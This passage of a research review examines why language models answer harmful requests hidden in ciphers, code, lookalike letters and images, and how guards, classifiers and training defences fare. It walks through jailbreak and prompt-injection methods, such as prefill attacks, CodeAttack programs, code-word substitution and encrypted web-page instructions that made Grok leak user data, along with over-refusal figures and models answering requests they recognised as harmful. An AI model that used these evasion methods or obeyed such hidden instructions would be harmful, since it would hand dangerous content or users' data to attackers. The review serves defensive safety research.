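Frank leaves open whether the models decoded the requests at all, and the study doesn't report how accurately they did so. In Phi-4-mini, the signal rose above the harmless level at layers 24 to 29, well after the gate at layer 13. The model might have recovered the meaning too late for the gate to respond, as Yona and colleagues suspect happens with redefined words. Or the late rise might come from processing a cipher, whatever its content. Huang and colleagues and Rivasseau found that small models often fail at ciphers taught in the prompt, so quite possibly these three never decoded most of the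 requests. In that case they couldn't have recognised the harm, and the study offers little evidence about the larger models that decode a request and then answer it.

### Recognised and answered anyway

Recognition stays intact in a different attack, the prefill attack. The attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply in an agreeable tone, and the model continues from there. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested this on 100 harmful requests. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused all of them without the prefill and 3% with it.

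A harm probe gave the harmful requests that the model now answered an average score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The average for answered requests was between 0.91 and 0.98 in three other small models, each from a different family. The probe reads the end of the prompt, which the model processes before it reaches the planted words, so the attack couldn't have lowered the score. The study shows that a strong internal signal of harm does not guarantee a refusal, but it doesn't show that the signal would stay strong under an attack that could affect it.

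Steering helped to locate the failure. Adding the harmfulness direction while the model processed its reply restored refusals for 48% of the requests, compared with an average of 14% for random changes of equal strength. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested a larger change, adding the average difference between the model's activations when refusing and when complying over the first half of the reply. This raised the refusal rate on new requests to 74%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Changes to the second half of the reply did very little.

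The planted words seem to work by the ordinary process of continuing text, which doesn't require the model to mistake the request for something else. In the study, blocking the early part of the reply from drawing on these words reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in a version of the model that had never had safety training, and so had no refusal to suppress. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' observation that a refusal rarely follows an eager opening.

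In an exploratory test with the same harm probe, the harm signal stayed high when the request was put in a role-play or a different tense, but collapsed for Base64, Morse code and reversed text that the model couldn't decode. This suggests that the model still detects a dangerous subject in past-tense requests, though it may be wrong about why the user is asking. The collapse for encoded text shows only that the model can't recognise harm in text it can't read. A test at three model sizes didn't support the study's prediction that this blind spot would shrink steadily as models got larger.

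### Do the signals carry over?

All of these comparisons assume that a direction or probe built from one kind of prompt measures the same thing on another. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 kinds of attack to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts. They then trained probes on five open models to predict from the end of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed, which is a different property from harm.

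When the training data included examples of every kind of attack, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models, and over 80% on three. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Accuracy often fell below random guessing. For the simplest probes, average accuracy ranged from 41% on Qwen 2.5 7B to 79% on a Mistral model that had no specific safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

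Low accuracy can overstate the difference. If a new attack raised every prompt's score by the same amount, a probe could still rank the prompts correctly while putting nearly all of them on the wrong side of its cut-off. Kirch and colleagues also accept that there may be a shared feature their probes were too simple to find. Their steering results give this some support, since they suggest that a single direction may miss much of what determines whether a model refuses. The models complied with 21.0% of plain harmful requests. Steering with a simple linear probe reduced this to 15.2%, and steering with a small neural network reduced it to 4.8%.

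Even in plain English, probes can depend heavily on wording. The harm probe in the prefill study gave an average score of 0.97 to requests phrased like its training examples and 0.49 to unsafe requests phrased differently. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) finds that models use the same refusal direction across languages but separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly in many of them. If a change of phrasing can halve a probe's score, a low score on ciphertext is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the harm. The model might represent it in a form that a probe trained on English doesn't detect.

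Another limitation is that most of the detailed measurements come from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the models that read ciphers well are mostly much larger and closed to outside researchers. DeepSeek-R1 would be a better subject because its weights are public and it answered about half of the harmful requests it received in Base64 and ROT13.

A researcher could first use harmless sentences to confirm that such a model decodes the cipher, and then encipher matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They could use some of the pairs to find a new direction in the model's activations, and the rest to test whether it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If the separation appeared before the model began its reply, and steering along the direction changed its answers, the model would have recognised the harm in some usable form. The separation might instead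 appear only after the model had written out the decoded words, which would suggest that it recognised the harm late.

Neither result would show how the model classified the exchange. Testing that would require a second probe, trained on the same harmless text presented once as a puzzle and once as a customer's message, as Ye and colleagues did when they put the same passages under different tags. If mistaken context is the cause, the probe should classify enciphered requests as puzzles, and steering the model's representations of them towards those of a customer's message should restore refusals.

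## Safety classifiers and the attempt to decode before screening

Experiments on a model's internals may eventually show why it answers encoded requests. Companies need to block such answers in the meantime, and many rely partly on safety classifiers. A classifier that can't read a cipher has little chance of judging the encoded request, so the obvious remedy is to decode the text before the classifier screens it.

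### Why guards miss encoded requests

A guard is trained mostly on plain-language examples, so a string like "onxr oernq" ("bake bread" in ROT13) is unfamiliar to it. If it blocks 95 of 100 harmful requests in English and 20 of the same requests in ROT13, its decode gap for ROT13, the difference between the two block rates, is 75 percentage points.

A guard can miss an encoded harmful request because it did not recover the meaning, or because it recovered the meaning but still labelled the request safe. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unread or Unenforced* that further training on correct verdicts can fix only the second fault. Haoyu Zhang, who compared the six mathematical encodings, led this study and two others in this section. The team tested two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in 19 encodings. They also trained a probe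 on each guard's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then tested it on the encoded versions.

Neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100 harmful requests written in cipher, and the probe showed no sign that either had decoded them. The clearest cases of a guard reading a request and still allowing it involved text with invisible characters between the letters, which looks normal on a screen, but these made up only 8 in 100 requests for one guard and 7 in 100 for the other.

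After Zhang and colleagues corrected for the length of the requests and set a stricter minimum score, the probe found decoded content in only four encodings per guard, none of them a cipher. With an ordinary significance test, it had appeared to find decoded content in 17 of the 19 encodings for one guard and 12 for the other. But the harmful and harmless requests differed in length, and encoding preserved the difference, so the probe could partly tell them apart without any decoded meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the ciphers as unmeasured. The most likely reason for the low block rates on ciphers is still that the guards can't read them, since both are small models.

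Guards are usually smaller than the models they protect because they have to be fast and cheap to run. *Unread or Unenforced* cites a proof by Fairoze and colleagues that any filter that runs much faster than its model must fail to separate harmful from harmless prompts in some cases. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a guard that decodes common codes as well as its model does.

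### Decoding the text or blocking it unread

A few lines of ordinary software can decode a standard code such as Base64. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small guard that detected 7 of 100 harmful requests in Base64, and all 100 when a program decoded them first. The guard detected none of 60 requests that another attack had broken up and restructured, because they contained no Base64 to decode.

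A program also needs the cipher's rule, and attackers can invent new ciphers. A general decoder therefore has to be a language model, which may decode wrongly without any sign of the error. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) found that small models often claimed to have decoded a Base64 request and then answered a harmless one they had made up. Mistral 7B answered one request about hacking with a recipe for tomato sauce. If such a model decoded requests for a guard, the guard would screen a question about tomato sauce and pass the original request to a larger model, which might decode it correctly.

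Another approach is to block anything that looks encoded. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting the characters per token. If a tokeniser splits "bake bread" into two tokens and "onxr oernq" into five, the average falls from five characters to two. The count takes almost no extra compute, because the system has to tokenise the text anyway, and it could catch a new cipher. But it can't distinguish a harmful request in ROT13 from a film spoiler in ROT13, and it would probably miss a request rewritten as a poem, because the poem's tokens are ordinary.

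A filter that blocks all encoded text would get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show this problem in the refusals of four models. They sent the models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, first in plain text and then with letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets. The table shows how many of each the models refused.

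| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Lookalikes, harmful | Lookalikes, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama 3.1 refused every request written in lookalike letters, harmful or harmless, so a test with only harmful requests would rank it the safest of the four models. Qwen2.5 still mostly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The prompts also announced the encoding and asked the model to work with it. In two of the four models, this announcement caused the failure to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, since the failure also occurred when the text inside was plain. A guard's block rate on encoded text should likewise be compared with its block rate on harmless requests encoded the same way.

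### Recovering, restating and screening

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of decoding prompts before screening them. They studied two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, which accept images as well as text, and paired each with five guards in turn. Four guards read only text, and the fifth, GuardReasoner-VL, also reads images.

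Suppose a user uploads a picture of the words "how to bake bread" and types "answer the question in the image". The defence first has the vision-language model transcribe the picture, then restate the request in plain English without answering it, for example as "the user wants instructions for baking bread". The guard screens the restatement, and if the restatement passes, the model answers the original input. An optional step, re-screening, also gives the guard the typed text and the transcription, and blocks the request if either version looks harmful.

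The researchers encoded 100 harmful requests from HarmBench in eleven ways. Five used text: set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 and CodeAttack's unfinished programs. The other six put the request in an image, for example as a numbered list, in faint grey letters, behind horizontal bars or scattered among harmless questions in a grid.

Their main measure is the ensemble rate, which counts a request as broken if any of the encodings gets a harmful answer:

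$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{ens}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\max_{a\in A}s_a(b)$$

Here *B* is the set of requests, *A* is the set of encodings, and *s*ₐ(*b*) is 1 if encoding *a* works on request *b* and 0 otherwise. An invented example with a model that should refuse baking questions shows why this can differ greatly from the average.

| Request | ROT13 works | Code works | Image works | Any works |
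|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cake | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pie | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scones | No | No | No | No |
| Success rate | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

The average success rate is 25%, but someone who tries all three encodings gets answers to three of the four questions, an ensemble rate of 75%. If all three encodings had worked only for the question about bread, the average and the ensemble rate would both be 25%. The average doesn't show whether the encodings fail on the same requests.

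With a guard and no decoding, the eleven encodings succeeded 17% to 20% of the time on average against Qwen2.5-VL, while the ensemble rate was between 66% and 84%, depending on the guard. The ensemble rate isn't comparable with the success rate of a single attack, because it allows eleven attempts. But it is the better measure of a defence, since a real attacker can also try all eleven.

The average attack success rate can even fall while the ensemble rate rises. SemanticSmooth, a rival defence, paraphrases a request several times and returns a response consistent with the majority. Doubling the paraphrases from five to ten lowered the average rate from 23.5% to 22.0% but raised the ensemble rate from 81% to 83%.

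### What decoding gained and cost

Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal on 300 harmless requests sent as text and 300 sent as images. The table gives the ensemble rate and over-refusal for two of the five guards. Llama Guard 3 did best without decoding. WildGuard did best with decoding, though Qwen3Guard tied with it on Qwen2.5-VL.

| Defence | Broken, Qwen2.5-VL | Over-refusal, Qwen2.5-VL | Broken, InternVL3 | Over-refusal, InternVL3 |
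|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 25.8% | 94% | 59.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 66% | 29.0% | 82% | 59.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, decoding | 78% | 33.2% | 81% | 62.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, decoding and re-screening | 49% | 35.5% | 61% | 63.8% |
| WildGuard alone | 77% | 48.2% | 86% | 74.8% |
| WildGuard, decoding | 68% | 62.3% | 70% | 81.5% |
| WildGuard, decoding and re-screening | 43% | 83.3% | 49% | 89.2% |

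On Qwen2.5-VL, the best result was 66% with a guard alone and 68% with decoding, although decoding lowered WildGuard's ensemble rate by 9 points and raised Llama Guard 3's by 12. On InternVL3, the best result improved from 82% to 70%. None of the ten changes from adding decoding alone remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Re-screening was more consistent, lowering the ensemble rate for all five guards on both models, to between 43% and 69%. Eight of the ten improvements remained significant after the same correction. But re-screening also increased over-refusal in every case. With three of the guards, 83% to 85% of the harmless requests were refused on Qwen2.5-VL and 89% to 91% on InternVL3.

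Llama Guard 3 improved with the smallest increase in over-refusal. On Qwen2.5-VL, adding both steps lowered its ensemble rate by 17 points and raised its over-refusal by 6.5, while WildGuard's ensemble rate fell by 34 points and its over-refusal rose by 35. But about half the harmful requests still got through Llama Guard 3. None of the 30 combinations of guard, model and defence brought the ensemble rate down to 40% while keeping over-refusal below 70%.

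These over-refusal rates don't predict how often ordinary users would be refused. The harmless requests came from a test set that is difficult for models, and InternVL3 refused nearly 60% of them without a guard. The ensemble rates have margins of error of 8 to 10 points, and rewording the decoding instruction changed one of them by 17 points. The direction of the trade-off is more reliable than any single figure because it recurred across guards and on 100 new harmful requests.

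Adjusting how readily the guards blocked requests didn't remove the trade-off either. Combining the defence with SemanticSmooth lowered the ensemble rate to 30%, but over-refusal stayed at 84%. Zhang and colleagues tested this combination with only one guard and one model.

### Why code is the hard case

The guards blocked 97.4% of the harmful requests in plain text but 43.4% of the same requests inside a CodeAttack program, a decode gap of 54 points. When the model first decoded the programs by restating them in plain English, the guards blocked even fewer, only 18% to 27%.

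A model asked to restate the underlying request in a program may describe the program instead. For example, an unfinished function might store the words "bake" and "bread" in a list, with a comment asking for the steps of the task they describe. The model may reply that the user wants someone to complete a function, without mentioning baking bread. When a judge compared such restatements with the original requests, Qwen2.5-VL had preserved the request in 4% of the programs and InternVL3 in 3%.

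Yet with no defence, Qwen2.5-VL gave harmful answers to 59% of the programs, so it could carry out a request that it hardly ever stated when asked. This fits the mistaken-context explanation, since the model described the exchange as a programming exercise, but the evidence is weak because the input did take the form of a programming exercise. Either way, the practical difficulty for a guard is that the harmful content may become explicit only when the model completes the program.

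Llama Guard 3, the apparent exception, blocked 94% of the requests in either form, but it was reacting partly to the program itself. It flagged 61% of harmless requests inside the program, compared with 10% in plain text. Decoding removed the program, which was most of the reason for blocking. CodeAttack's success rate against Qwen2.5-VL then rose from 2% to 49%, which explains why decoding raised Llama Guard 3's ensemble rate. Re-screening helped mainly because the guard's input included the program again.

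The overall result for decoding depends heavily on CodeAttack. With that attack removed from the eleven, decoding alone gives a significant improvement in nine of the ten combinations of guard and model, and re-screening adds a further significant improvement in only two. *Blind, Not Weak* therefore shows that an attacker who can also use code can get around decoding, not that decoding is useless.

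### Text and images fail differently

In the image attacks, the typed part of the message was a harmless placeholder, so a text-only guard never received the harmful words. In the main measurements it blocked none of these attacks, which is why the paper's title calls such guards blind. Transcribing the images raised the block rate to between 67% and 90%. This is a large gain, but it is little evidence of whether guards can understand encoded language, because most of the images contained the request in ordinary English.

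Letting guards read the images helped them block more attacks, but the increase in harmless images blocked varied widely. On Qwen2.5-VL, Llama Guard 3's block rate rose by 70 percentage points for attacks and 9 for harmless images, while WildGuard's rose by 84 and 69. GuardReasoner-VL, which could already see the images, gained only 17 points on attacks.

For images of plain words, transcription is the step that matters. Restating the transcription in plain English then made WildGuard more lenient. It blocked 92% of the attacks and 69% of the harmless images from the raw transcription, but about 69% and 48% after the restatement. Both rates fell by similar amounts, much as they might if the guard were simply set to be less strict.

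With text encodings, the guard already had the text, and the result depended on whether the model could restate it. A judge found that the following shares of restatements preserved the request.

| Encoding | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 44% | 23% |
| Formal logic | 18% | 12% |
| Classical Chinese | 27% | 28% |
| Base64 | 0% | 0% |
| CodeAttack | 4% | 3% |
| Average of the six image encodings | 60.8% | 83.2% |

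Decoding a prompt before screening it could help even when the restatement was imperfect. On Qwen2.5-VL, attacks written as set theory problems succeeded 47% of the time without a defence, 12% with WildGuard alone, and 1% with WildGuard and decoding together. A restatement can lose the details of a request and still sound harmful enough to block.

Base64 was the only true cipher in the set, and it barely tested the defence. Neither model could decode it, and with no defence it succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL only 1% of the time. The classical Chinese attack was also weaker than it should have been, because the model that wrote the translations refused 26 of the 100 requests. The results therefore can't show how well decoding would protect a large model that reads ciphers fluently. Such a model should decode better, but it would also be better at answering any encoded requests the guard missed.

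### Classifiers that read the answer

All five guards in *Blind, Not Weak* screened only the input. A second classifier can check the model's answer before it reaches the user. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, trained a pair of classifiers to screen both inputs and outputs. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which content to block and which to allow. For chemistry, it might allow an explanation of household chemicals and forbid instructions for purifying a restricted one.

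A language model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers from these rules. The researchers then translated the examples, paraphrased them and applied known jailbreaks to them, so the classifiers would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. The classifiers generally performed better as the researchers used more kinds of variation.

The output classifier checks the answer after every token and can stop it partway through. A user may try to evade it by asking for the answer in code. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to agree on a code, or to disguise an answer so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. The input classifier can block such an exchange without decoding it, because arranging a secret code is itself a warning sign.

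The researchers offered up to $15,000 to people who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the harmful questions in a field. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to use.

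A later version of the classifiers, trained on rules about chemical weapons, was more practical. It blocked 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The test included only attempts that had worked on a model without refusal training, which left out many weak ones. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

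### Reading the request and answer together

Attackers can exploit the use of separate classifiers for the request and the answer. If a user tells a model to call flour "snow" and yeast "sand", a classifier that checks only the answer receives text about mixing snow with sand and detects nothing to block. An attacker can also scatter pieces of a request through a long harmless text, so that the input classifier detects no request before the model puts the pieces together.

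In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, which rereads the prompt and the answer so far as the answer grows. They then reduced the compute needed by adding a first stage that screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the protected model's activations. The system ran in the background for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, without affecting replies. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal.

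Paid testers attacked each version. A version had a serious weakness if an attack got it to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per million attempts | Computing cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% |
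| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

Finding two weaknesses in 226,000 attempts is weak evidence of improvement, because testers would have found only about four at the older design's rate. The three newer systems together had eight weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. This is stronger evidence, but the bounty rules and questions changed between tests. Expert testers outside the programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

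The two studies measured very different things, so the 0.05% flag rate does not refute the trade-off in *Blind, Not Weak*. Anthropic's classifiers look for a few kinds of weapons content in all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. The open guards had to judge many kinds of harm, and they were tested on harmless requests that models often refuse. Anthropic could also train its classifiers on disguised text and check the answers, neither of which Zhang and colleagues tried.

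A probe on a model's activations may detect the meaning of an enciphered request without a separate decoder, but only if the model has recovered that meaning. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested such probes on a Llama 3.1 model with five ciphers and found that they did little better than chance, apparently because the model couldn't interpret the text. A model that can't interpret a request can't answer it usefully either, which makes this failure less serious.

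### Ciphers against a deployed classifier

Zhu and colleagues, who measured the jailbreak tax on Claude models, also tested how often their jailbreaks got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that had this protection, and counted any exchange the classifier didn't block as an evasion.

Most of the ciphers almost never evaded the classifier. A few complex ones evaded it 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy on harmless science questions by about a third. The study's most effective attack used an automated search against the classifier rather than a cipher. It evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, with less than 5% loss of accuracy.

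The deployed classifier seems to have closed much of the decode gap for ciphers. The evasion rates may overstate the danger of complex ciphers, because if the model misread a request, the exchange might contain nothing harmful to block. On the other hand, Zhu and colleagues used ready-made jailbreaks and didn't adapt each cipher to the classifier, so a determined attacker might do better. With only 25 requests, each one also changes the evasion rate by four percentage points.

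### Text that becomes readable after the check

In August 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that encrypted instructions could make xAI's assistant Grok leak users' chats and personal data, two months after researchers had told the company. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains that the instructions were on a web page that Grok decrypted while summarising it, and that the method also got past safety rules in Google's Gemini. The researchers believe existing safeguards missed the instructions because they scanned the page as fixed text. Townsend (2026) writes in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* that the instructions stayed hidden until they were decrypted inside a trusted environment.

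The attack on Grok was prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, but it shows a limit of decoding before screening that applies to both. An assistant that can run programs may decrypt text long after the first check, so a guard also has to screen the decrypted text before the assistant acts on it. An exchange classifier could do this only if its input included the output of the assistant's tools as well as the conversation.

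## Training and reasoning as defences

A guard has to recover the meaning of an encoded request before judging it. The model behind the guard often recovers that meaning anyway, so developers also try to make the model refuse what it has decoded. They can add encoded requests to its safety training, train it to treat plain and disguised requests alike, have it reason before answering, or use the signs of harm in its activations. Each method is based on an assumption about why refusal failed, so its results are also evidence about the cause.

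The main drawback of these defences is over-refusal, since programmers use Base64, puzzle setters use ciphers and students use set theory. A fair test needs harmless requests in the same encodings as the harmful ones, as it does for guards, but few studies of these defences include any.

### Learning to refuse in one encoding

If encoded jailbreaks succeed because safety data leaves out encodings, as mismatched generalisation suggests, the obvious remedy is to add encoded examples to that data. How well this works depends on whether a model trained to refuse requests in one encoding also refuses them in others.

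Peng, Long and colleagues (2024), a different Peng from the one who translated requests into logic, ran an early test in *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking*. A language game alters words by a simple rule, as when Pig Latin turns "bake bread" into "akebay eadbray". The researchers invented eight such games, which inserted characters, moved letters, or swapped vowels or symbols. Requests written in these games often got past the refusals of leading models of the time. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B to refuse harmful requests in one game, tested it on all eight, and repeated this for each game.

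The model gave harmful answers to at most 3% of requests in the game it had trained on, but to an average of 47% in the other seven. Peng and colleagues conclude that the training did not generalise, but they don't give the success rates before training, so 47% might be an improvement.

The results suggest that little carried over from one game to another, because the success rate depended almost entirely on which game the researchers tested. Requests with swapped vowels, for instance, succeeded between 65% and 72% of the time after training on any of the other seven games. Training helped only a little even between two very similar games, which both inserted characters before alternate letters. After training on one of them, the other had a success rate of 26% or 28%, compared with 33% or 36% after training on an unrelated game.

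An even smaller change undid the protection. In a game that inserted a fixed string between letters, the trained model answered 2% of harmful requests. When the researchers changed the string, it answered between 75% and 98%. The model had apparently learned to react to the string itself. This shortcut was easy to learn because every training request in the game was paired with a refusal, while the harmless examples came from an ordinary dataset of general questions. A model that took the shortcut would also refuse a harmless puzzle in the same game, but Peng and colleagues did not test this.

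The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about causes than it seems. Mistaken context predicts that refusal should spread to other forms that suggest a game, and mismatched generalisation predicts that it should spread to close relatives. Refusal spread little in either case, but a model that has learned only to avoid one string has not learned anything general enough to test either prediction.

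Later results are mixed. Training OLMo 2 on unusual token splits also protected it against spelling mistakes, but after training on the CodeMimicry attack, Llama 3 8B still answered most new requests written in the same form. Chua and colleagues tested whether training on requests in ordinary language protects against disguised ones. As a baseline for their own method, they gave two models conventional refusal training on a standard collection of harmful requests, then tried four attacks. The table gives the attack success rates.

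| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording by a second model | 47.0% | 4.7% | 74.8% | 15.7% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 72.8% | 27.5% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% |
| Program to complete (CodeAttack) | 35.0% | 45.5% | 41.7% | 50.5% |

The models' refusals generalised well to new wordings and to fiction, but not to code. The increase for code may be chance, since each figure comes from a single training run, but the contrast with the other attacks is large on both models. Mismatched generalisation predicts this contrast. A simple version of mistaken context fits this result less well, because a nested story also suggests an exchange where refusals are rare, yet the training worked against nested stories. The extra training also raised the refusal rate for harmless questions that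 sound alarming, from 10.9% to 23.9% on Llama and from 9.1% to 33.9% on Qwen.

### Matching plain and disguised requests

Consistency training starts from the observation that the model already handles the plain request correctly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, use the model's own answer to the plain request as the target for the disguised one. Suppose a model should refuse baking questions, and does refuse "How do I bake bread?", but answers the question inside a role-play. The trainers record the refusal and train the model to give it in the role-play too. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise, which in simpler notation is

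$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{P(y\mid d_i)}$$

where *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the disguised versions of the request and *y* is the model's original answer to the plain one. The term *P*(*y* | *d*ᵢ) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer when it receives the disguise *d*ᵢ. The sum is small only if the answer is likely under every disguise.

A second version matches activations instead of answers. It trains the model so that its activations on the disguised prompt resemble those on the plain prompt at the final tokens the two prompts share.

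Both versions assume that the disguise should make no difference. This fits the mistaken-context explanation, because the training teaches the model not to treat the disguise as evidence about the kind of exchange. But output matching also adds disguised requests with correct answers to the training data, so it should work just as well if the cause is mismatched generalisation.

Irpan and colleagues disguised requests from HarmBench with role-play, added text and long lists of harmless questions. They kept the cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off. The first two columns of results come from separate sets of jailbreaks.

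| Training | Harmful answers, ClearHarm | Harmful answers, WildguardTest | Refused, harmless but alarming | Refused, harmless in jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Matching outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |

Matching outputs stopped nearly all the jailbreaks in the first set, but the model then refused more than a quarter of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The last column is the closest the study comes to a test on harmless disguised requests, though it covers only 105 of them. This side effect was smaller on Gemma 3 27B, where refusals of harmless requests in jailbreak style rose from 2.9% to 10.6% and harmful answers on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0%.

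The training data probably explains much of this tendency to refuse harmless encoded requests. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused in plain form, so every disguised prompt in training called for a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless examples would help. The same method could produce them by encoding harmless requests in ROT13 and training the model to give its normal answers to the plain versions. Training on both kinds of example would not reward the model for refusing a prompt just because it is encoded.

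None of the disguises they describe is a cipher. Matching outputs should extend easily to ciphers, because the answer to "bake bread" can also serve as the target for its ROT13 version, "onxr oernq". Matching activations is harder, because the two versions share no words and the only tokens to compare would be the few tags that end every prompt.

In experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, Irpan and colleagues tracked the activations of Gemma 3 4B while training it to give matching answers to plain and altered prompts. The activations for the two kinds of prompt moved further apart, even as the answers became more alike. The model seems to have learned a new way to produce the right answer rather than to represent the two prompts as the same. If jailbreaks work similarly, a model could learn to refuse a disguised request while still placing it in the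 wrong context.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how far such training transfers. In one test, they gave Gemma 3 27B a list of individually innocuous biographical facts that together suggested it was a particular person, and it tended to adopt that identity. Training the model to match its normal outputs despite facts about Hitler stopped it from adopting any of the 43 other identities tested. This is much wider transfer than Peng and colleagues found between language games. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but it may matter that the targets here were ordinary answers, which a model can't learn to give by refusing whenever it detects a pattern.

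Gautam and colleagues also found that output matching on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy, but such transfer isn't dependable. When they matched activations to keep a model calm under repeated rejection by the user, the model became less stable and refused fewer harmful requests. They cite work by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can reinforce faults a model already has. A model that answers a harmful request in plain English would learn to answer every disguised version too, which is why Irpan and colleagues filtered their examples.

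### Reasoning before answering

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The model first learns from examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant rules. A second model that has access to the rules then scores its answers, and training rewards the better ones. In the paper's best-known example, a user asked o1 in ROT13 for help in evading the police and added instructions meant to prevent a refusal. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, identified it as an attempted trick and went through the rules. It then refused.

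Reasoning as a defence assumes that the model has the knowledge it needs but fails to apply it in time. Writing out the decoded words turns an unfamiliar input into plain English, where safety training is strongest, so reasoning should help against mismatched generalisation. It also gives the model a chance to correct a mistaken context. The model should still answer harmless encoded messages, since it judges their decoded content. Reasoning offers less protection if the model recognises the harm and finds a reason to answer anyway.

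The last possibility is common in models without such training, according to Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*. Yang tested nine models, several of which let the user switch thinking on or off. In comparisons within the same model, thinking raised the success rate of jailbreaks in 41 of 48 cases and lowered it in four. A few of these comparisons may be duplicates, because one attack has almost identical results on both test sets for the four open models compared. The increases were often substantial. On Qwen3 8B, thinking raised the success rate of the most effective attack from 22.9% to 40.2%.

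Yang reports that about a third of the harmful answers mentioned educational purposes and about 80% contained words typical of a refusal. Yang takes this to mean that the models knew the requests were harmful. The 80% figure is probably too high, because the list of words includes "never" and "is not", which turn up in almost any long text. Yang also found that harmful answers followed longer thinking, but this may be because planning an answer takes more words than declining.

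Yang reversed the effect on most models with a small change, which was to start the model's thinking with a statement that it would first check whether the request was safe and refuse if not. This cut the success rate of the most effective attack on Qwen3 8B from 40.2% to zero, but on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the rate only fell from 97.1% to 97.0%. The models almost never wrote an explicit safety check without the added statement, but the open Qwen3 models did so 69% of the time with it. Yang did not report how the change affected harmless requests, and it might well make models refuse more of them.

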